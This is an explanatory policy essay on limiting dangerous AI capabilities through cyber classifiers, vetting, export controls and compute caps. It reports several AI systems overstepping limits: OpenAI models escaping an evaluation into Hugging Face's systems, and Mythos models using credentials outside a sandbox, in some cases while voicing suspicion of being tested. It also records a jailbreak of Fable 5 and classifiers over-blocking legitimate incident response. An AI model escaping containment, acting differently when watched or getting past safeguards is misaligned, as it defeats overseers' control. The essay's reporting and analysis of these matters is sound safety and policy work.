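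A *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat this design. More than 1,000 hours of testing before the launch found none, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Better classifiers can't solve the whole problem, because the text of a request rarely shows who is asking or whether they own the system they want to test. Anthropic gets that information by vetting people through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

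| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

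An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own attack-testing team must show that the company has a real security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses. Most members must also let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse.

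Anthropic can also give defenders the results of a capability without giving them access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that runs Mythos 5 in the background. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't tell Mythos 5 to write an exploit. The safeguard still depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a list of flaws in someone else's program is useful to an attacker.

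### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much cruder restriction. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that similar models would soon spread to less careful actors. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

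The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the same day that the restriction sounded "necessary to me". But Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and by withholding all of it because of what hackers might do, Anthropic also kept it from mathematicians and accountants.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic says that in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

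Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on the same day, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Releasing two versions let the public use the model for nearly everything nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. Fable 5's classifiers were a much more selective restriction than withholding the model, but they also made the restriction depend on software that someone might trick.

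### The June export controls

The US government soon had doubts about that software. On 12 June it applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the government had shut down a public model over help that people could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but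 anyone with access to the other models could check its claims.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on an official evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

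The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. The companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion.

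### Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic set looser limits for Opus 5 in July. Anyone can use it to search source code, the text that programmers write, for flaws. The classifiers block simulated attacks and exploit writing. They also block searches for flaws in finished programs in machine code, which Anthropic considers more typical of malicious users. Anthropic itself therefore made very strong flaw-finding public less than four months after it announced Mythos Preview.

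OpenAI uses a similar system. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", a level of cyber ability in its risk framework. The version it released to the public in September refuses advanced cyber requests. Selected security teams can get less restricted models through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which added a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November.

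Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much ability these limits hold back. AISI tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 for Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

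A real company would be harder to attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, that the testers had turned off one important Windows protection, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a few hundred dollars is very little for an attack on a well-secured network, so much now depends on the classifiers and the vetting.

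### What the blocks cost users

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking. Most of the interrupted users probably meant no harm. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is malicious (an invented figure) and that the safeguards catch every one. If they trigger in 5% of sessions, or 50 in every 1,000, then 49 of those 50 are harmless.

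Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 to block requests about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Most of that reduction presumably comes from allowing more uses, such as searching source code. Help Net Security reports that in November, early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety.

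These averages are a poor guide to how classifiers affect the people who most need the blocked skills. A classifier that never flags someone writing invoicing software may flag every step of a break-in investigation. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while investigating an AI-driven attack on its own systems.

The company needed to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the attacker had done, and it wanted to use AI. This meant pasting in real attack commands, and the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

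The October version of Anthropic's programme allows this kind of work at its lowest tier, but two days is a long wait during an attack, so a company has to apply before it needs help. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house, which also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence within the company. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. However, its own defence relied on an open-weight model, which complicates the argument for banning such models to protect defenders.

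### How long access limits hold

Access limits stop working once attackers can download an equally capable model. By vetting its customers, a company can therefore delay attackers for at most as long as the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones for experts with ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the institute's simulated company networks, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

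The open models were also cheap and barely restricted. One long attempt on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

Later evidence points to a similar lag. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test in July found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, better than GLM-5.2 at offensive tasks but far behind the leading US models. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with exploits. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 at the level that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the lag has grown.

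A test by the company Vals, in which models tried to break into two simulated corporate networks, suggests a smaller gap on some tasks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a report in WIRED. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

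If a lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against that inference because its tests compared open models with closed models that predate the big jump in April. Exploit writing, where Kimi K3 was weakest, may take longer to copy than the skills used on a simulated network.

Access limits may lengthen the lag. Some developers use *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the better model is public and won't write exploits, its answers will contain few exploits to learn from. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits.

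### What defenders fixed in the meantime

A delay of a few months can do lasting good if defenders use it to repair software. By June, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The flaws known to have been repaired include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

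Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking reports, telling the right people and writing patches. It did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed. CyberScoop reports that users of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Patches are a better measure of progress, but the product then ran on Opus 4.8, which anyone could use. The figure therefore shows what defenders can do with AI, but not what they gained from having a restricted model first.

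The best evidence on the head start comes from a study described in a social media post embedded in Mediafax's article. The study compared 13 large US companies in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 more per company each month, against a baseline of 29. The number of flaws found by the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, however, the gain was only about 40%.

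The smaller figure is probably fairer, because large firms elsewhere resemble the partners more closely and could use other advanced AI models. Even that figure may not reflect the effect of access alone, since Anthropic chose the partners. The study also counted disclosures, and a disclosed flaw remains dangerous on every unpatched machine. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Once a fix is published, attackers can therefore exploit the flaw before slow organisations install the fix.

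Mozilla's experience with Firefox is more encouraging. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, says each round of work with new Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs. Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1, so plenty had remained. But defenders can benefit without finding every bug. If Mozilla always has a model six months ahead of the one attackers can use, it can remove most of the flaws the attackers' model could find.

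### Resilience or withholding

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should focus on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that controls on who gets AI would constantly erode, because rivals can match leading models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is why controls on them work to some extent.

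A government that insisted on keeping a capability scarce would have to keep extending its restrictions, from open-weight models to paid access to closed ones, and might end up licensing research. The essay calls an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected harm instead of demonstrated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making rules. The June export controls fit that description well. They took a product away from every user because of what some might do, through a letter that took effect immediately.

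The argument is much weaker against a company that voluntarily gives defenders a model first. The essay accepts that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time. The disagreement is therefore over how much defenders can do in a few months, which depends on who they are. Mozilla can fix Firefox and send the update to its users, but a hospital with old equipment that no longer receives patches may gain nothing from six months' warning.

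Restricting access also leaves most defenders out. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Because so few organisations are given access, AI companies gain unusual power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht fears that governments will take over this gatekeeping and use it to concentrate power.

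After the Zero Energy results in December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to prepare. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's advice includes taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch. Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that none of this was new. That is a problem for both sides of the argument, because organisations that have ignored this advice for years may well waste a six-month head start, and they may not become resilient just because a government makes resilience a priority.

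On this evidence, withholding a capability is worth doing for software with a few capable maintainers and automatic updates, where a single repair protects millions of people. It does much less for organisations that are slow to install patches, which need resilience whether or not AI companies restrict access. Defenders also need a new head start with each stronger model, whereas a system that can contain a break-in is safer against all of them.

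### When the developer is the user

Vetting customers doesn't control what happens inside the AI company. Developers have to run their strongest models before release, often with the safeguards off, to measure what the models can do. The attack on Hugging Face came from this kind of testing. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had arisen during an evaluation of OpenAI's own models.

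The models got out of their test environment and into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, where they reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models or datasets on its platform. The attack did not involve misuse by a customer, so stricter classifiers on public products or more careful identity checks would not have prevented it. OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike to review the incident.

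A company can reduce this risk by isolating its test systems better, or by training models to stay within the limits of a task. Anthropic tests whether its models stay within those limits, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks can only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside a test harder to predict.

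## How a general limit on compute slows AI, and by how much

A general limit on compute restricts what an AI company can build, so unlike vetting customers, it also limits the AI available inside the company. The length of the delay depends mostly on how far better algorithms can make up for missing compute. Researchers disagree about that, and depending on who is right, the same freeze on compute could delay a hazard by a few months or by more than a decade.

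### Why governments would limit compute

Sastry and colleagues give the usual reasons for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Governments can detect large numbers of AI chips because the chips fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Governments can also count chips and keep them from a particular company, and only a few firms make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier AI depends on these chips, since the computing resources used for training have roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

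Parts of the supply chain for advanced chips depend on a single company. ASML, a Dutch company, sells all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss, a German firm. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so smuggling is unlikely.

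Large training runs are also hard to hide. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Anyone training a rival in secret would have to keep about that many chips busy for months while pretending to use them for something else. Businesses also declare expensive equipment to get tax relief, which leaves a record of it.

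### What a limit can cover

A cap on each training run is the simplest rule, but it doesn't restrict most research. Calero estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs use about 10% of a company's research and development compute, although that figure comes mainly from one company in one year. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which companies use to find better algorithms. A company that reaches the cap can therefore keep finding ways to train better models within it.

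Calero would cap the total compute a company spends on research in a year and tax amounts just below the cap at a rising rate. A cap on single runs would remain as a backstop, in case a company put its whole allowance into one run. Companies could earn a bigger allowance by showing they could manage faster progress safely. Calero also wants the caps to rise gradually. Preparation is most useful when a dangerous capability is close, because researchers can then study systems much like the ones they fear. A gradual rise gives them more time at that stage than an early pause does.

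*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes limiting compute for capability research indirectly, by setting minimum shares for other uses. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the safety work, including most of its code. Regulators then wouldn't need to judge what counts as safety research, because a company would gain little from labeling capability research as safety research if it had to share the results with its rivals.

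Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause, though companies would still earn money from their existing models. Outside auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures. The companies would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise they could have customers do some of the research computing for them.

Limiting research to a fixed share of a company's compute sets the company back once but does not slow it further. Suppose a company spends half its compute on research and must cut that to 5%. It immediately loses nine-tenths of its research compute, but if it keeps buying chips, the remaining 5% grows as fast as the half would have. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a similar weakness. Most of the time gained with a constant share comes at lower capability levels, and the group would rather slow down later,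 when the risks are greater.

In October 2026, Fithian, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers proposed that factories stop making chips that can train models. Factories would instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run an existing model but lack some of the operations that training requires. Some of these could have an approved model's weights built into the circuits. Inspectors would register existing chips and check that nobody trained models on them until the new chips replaced them. Holliday told Nautilus that this "hardwired pause" might last ten years. The plan requires both the United States and China to take part, and its proposers concede in Mint that it could fail without a thorough enough count of existing chips.

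The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, which the institute considers the only acceptable response to the risk of AI taking over. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors would enforce such an agreement by trying to find every cluster of chips that isn't trivially small and checking that the chips only do permitted work, such as running existing models.

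Most of these designs restrict training but let companies run finished models as much as they like. Aguirre's proposal also caps how fast AI systems may run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that if someone has already trained a dangerous model, limits on training come too late, and only limits on running it will help.

### The delay if algorithms keep improving

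Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that a hazardous capability needs 100 times as much effective compute as today's best models have. The time until it arrives is then

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The figure of 100 is invented, but there are estimates for both growth rates. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, which they say closely matches a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. If we round these rates to 5-fold for compute and 3-fold for algorithms, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the hazard arrives in 1.7 years.

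If a government froze training compute at today's level, only the algorithms would improve. If they improved 3-fold a year, they would take 4.2 years to supply the whole 100-fold increase, and the freeze would delay the hazard by 2.5 years. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten that delay considerably.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Arrival if compute grows 5-fold a year | Arrival if compute is frozen | Delay |
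|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

The 6-fold and 16-fold rates both fall within the 95% range that Whitfill and colleagues give for their estimate, which works out at roughly 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. At the bottom of that range, the freeze would delay the hazard by almost five years, and at the top by less than five months. Nobody can promise a particular delay from a compute freeze while this rate, the main number in the calculation, is so uncertain.

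The delay also depends on how much effective compute the dangerous capability needs. If it needed only 10 times today's level, every figure in the table would halve, so a freeze delays the nearest capabilities least.

### If better algorithms also need compute

That calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute is available. Whitfill and his co-authors doubt this. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, so limiting compute may slow algorithmic progress too.

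They measure AI progress by METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and C is training compute, so the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, which comes from the economics of innovation, the speed of algorithmic progress, dA/dt, depends on the compute used for experiments, E. λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

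Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, everything on the right-hand side then depends on the growth of compute:

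growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues argue that ε is constant, because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They tested whether ε is constant on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but share the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and test, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8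 times as long. But the curve flattened slightly at the top of the compute range, and they don't treat two families as decisive.

The two views of algorithmic progress imply very different delays for the same limit. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow 100-fold. In the last column, algorithmic progress starts at 3-fold a year but depends on compute.

| Research compute | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year regardless | Algorithms depend on compute |
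|---|---|---|
| Grows 5-fold every year | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Grows 5-fold every two years | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |
| Stops growing | 4.2 years | 16 years if β = 0.5, 90 years if β = 1 |

In the bottom row, the researchers still have their existing chips, so algorithms keep improving, but each gain takes longer to find. With β = 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same multiple. The 90-year figure shows how much the result depends on whether experiments are the bottleneck, and is not a forecast.

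Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to a slowdown that might happen without any government limit. OpenAI's spending forecasts, reported by The Information, imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. On those figures, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. AI that can do them with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening curve suggests they might, the delays are longer, and AI that can do week-long tasks with 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

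The model leaves out the scenario that worries many supporters of a slowdown, a *software-only take-off*, in which AI systems do the research themselves and rapidly improve their successors without any more chips. It assumes that a shortage of compute, and never a shortage of researchers, holds back better algorithms. The paper acknowledges this and claims accuracy only until such a take-off begins. In a version of the model that includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumes that OpenAI's staff would grow 1.6-fold a year, and a company that could run thousands of competent AI researchers would add labour much faster.

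The model also relies on a historical trend that has since changed. In that trend, time horizons doubled every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If compute growth did not speed up to match, something else contributed to the faster doubling, and time horizons don't follow compute as closely as the model requires.

Which calculation fits depends partly on the type of limit. A cap on single training runs doesn't restrict experiments, so algorithms can keep improving, and the calculations that give shorter delays fit better. Such a cap may still slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since Calero notes that some discoveries only work at scale. Reasoning models, for example, would have been no use at the size of GPT-2. A cap on all research compute also restricts experiments, so it should gain more time while people still do most of the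 research. That is a good reason to prefer it to a cap on single runs, even though it is harder to enforce.

### Ways round a limit

A developer that can't train a bigger model can use more compute to run the one it has. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the methods: sampling many answers and choosing among them, having the model reason longer, combining several models, or building software that lets the model work as an agent. It argues that models trained below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can reach frontier-level performance this way. Suppose such methods helped as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute (an invented figure). The hazard would need 10 times more effective compute instead of 100, so with compute frozen, it would arrive in 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

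Running a model this way costs money on every task, so it helps a well-funded attacker with one important target more than it helps thousands of small attackers. But the hardwired pause would allow it on a vast scale, because factories would keep making chips for running models. Aguirre's cap on running speed would restrict it, but would also limit products that people already use.

Better algorithms also shrink the training runs that inspectors have to find. If Astra took 100,000 chips for about five months, and efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the same result would need about 1,200 chips after four years, 400 after five and two after ten. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. Fithian and his colleagues accept that the length of their pause depends on gains in training efficiency. A ten-year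 pause therefore seems realistic only if a shortage of compute slows algorithmic progress, much as Whitfill's model predicts.

Monitoring won't necessarily stop those gains. Inspectors can review what happens on the chips they know about, but as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, they can't prevent people from developing new methods in a secret data centre and using them there. Some algorithmic work needs very few chips anyway.

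Companies could also evade limits on research compute by labeling experiments as customer service, or by splitting into several firms that each get a full allowance. Calero proposes counting the operations in every job, including failed ones, and comparing the total with the chips the company owns. A single very large training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason to keep a cap on single runs as a backstop.

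### What happens when a limit ends

Factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep improving algorithms while a limit is in force. When it ends, companies can use all the chips and algorithms they have accumulated. People in the field call this stored-up progress an *overhang*.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose, using the earlier numbers, that a two-year cap holds training runs at today's size while companies keep buying chips at the usual rate and algorithms improve 3-fold a year. When the cap ends, companies have 25 times the chips and algorithms that are 9 times as efficient, so they can train with 225 times today's effective compute. The hazard requires only 100 times, so it becomes reachable as soon as the cap ends, after 2 years instead of the 1.7 it would take without a cap. The two-year cap therefore delays the hazard by less than four months, plus the time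 it takes to train the model.

If the number of chips had stayed frozen as well, companies would still have had most of the progress left to make, and the same two years would have delayed the hazard by 1.2 years. Limits on chip production therefore have a more lasting effect than limits on how companies use their chips, which favours the hardwired pause. They also do more harm if they turn out to have been unnecessary, because the missing factories take time to build.

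An overhang may shrink during a long slowdown. Calero points out that chips improve partly because makers sell so many of them, so several years of weaker demand would slow hardware progress too. A chip shortage would also limit the overhang, since few spare chips would pile up. Calero still thinks a short early pause can backfire, because companies might be catching up quickly just as they reach the dangerous stage.

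*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In its scenario, a year-long pause at the start adds 0.028 to a company's accumulated risk during the pause and reduces later risk by 0.201. The increase is small because the company's current AI model is not very dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases total risk, because the company is holding a dangerous model while it waits.

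The disagreement is about whether rapid catching up is dangerous in itself. In the model, moving twice as fast doubles the risk per month, so each step forward carries the same risk at any speed. If risk rises more steeply than that, the paper acknowledges that catching up after a pause could make things worse. Nobody has data on how steeply risk rises with speed, but the steeper assumption seems more natural to anyone who thinks safety researchers need time to study each new model.

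An overhang also makes cheating more tempting for rival countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) imagines that the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If both keep adding chips during the pause, a country that secretly resumes work near the end can advance much faster than one that cheats at the beginning, so inspectors have less time to catch a breach as the pause goes on. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast take-off if an international agreement collapsed.

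### Would other countries slow down too?

A US limit on American companies' compute wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but it would probably slow them somewhat, because they learn a great deal from American models. They train on the models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and buy specialised training data more cheaply once it is no longer new.

An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't train on American models' answers. It draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. That fits the arithmetic above, since effective compute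 that grows 15-fold a year takes just over 12 months to grow 16-fold.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Those figures imply that Chinese companies would advance at roughly half their usual speed without new American models to learn from. The lead would last longer under a milder limit. If American companies cut their research compute tenfold, they would still have about 1.6 times as much as their Chinese rivals, assuming both had devoted the same share of their chips to research before the cut.

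Followers can learn from a model without access to it, and sometimes they only need to know that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge spreads when researchers gossip or change jobs, or when rivals work out a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of the protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

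American companies now try to stop others from training on their models' answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data collected for such training has fallen by 90 to 99%, although it expects people to find ways around its safeguards. Preventing this training lengthens the American lead, but it also makes Chinese companies less dependent on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

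These estimates suggest that the United States could slow down alone for perhaps a year before it lost the lead. Most of the delays that supporters of a general limit hope for are longer, so they would need China's agreement. A slowdown by one country could also increase the overall danger. In one set of calculations in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two American safety rules (a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before companies use new models for AI research) reduced the chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one, because the follower kept racing.

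US politicians may never feel that their lead over China is large enough to allow a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models had trailed in test after test for a year, yet commentators kept describing China as about to catch up. If evidence doesn't reduce that fear, better estimates of the lead won't make a slowdown more likely.

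### Two real cases

No government has yet limited compute to slow AI as a whole, but the United States has reduced the supply to Chinese developers. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute.

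Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Tencent's president has also said that its model training will slow.

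By the simple calculation, the effect on China as a whole would be much smaller. Losing a quarter of its compute would set it back about five or six weeks if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Moonshot expects far worse because it depends much more on foreign data centres than its larger rivals do, and some of those rivals have stockpiled chips. A limit on supply can therefore do serious harm to one company without slowing its country much.

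Z.ai's experience shows how hard it will be to measure the rule's effect. Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already late before the rule could have had much effect, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from copying their models. In *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those safeguards mainly slow updates to existing models, whereas the loss of compute slows the large pretraining runs behind new ones. The safeguards and the loss of compute came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters while using 750 billion. If that is true, it is an example of better algorithms making up for scarce chips.

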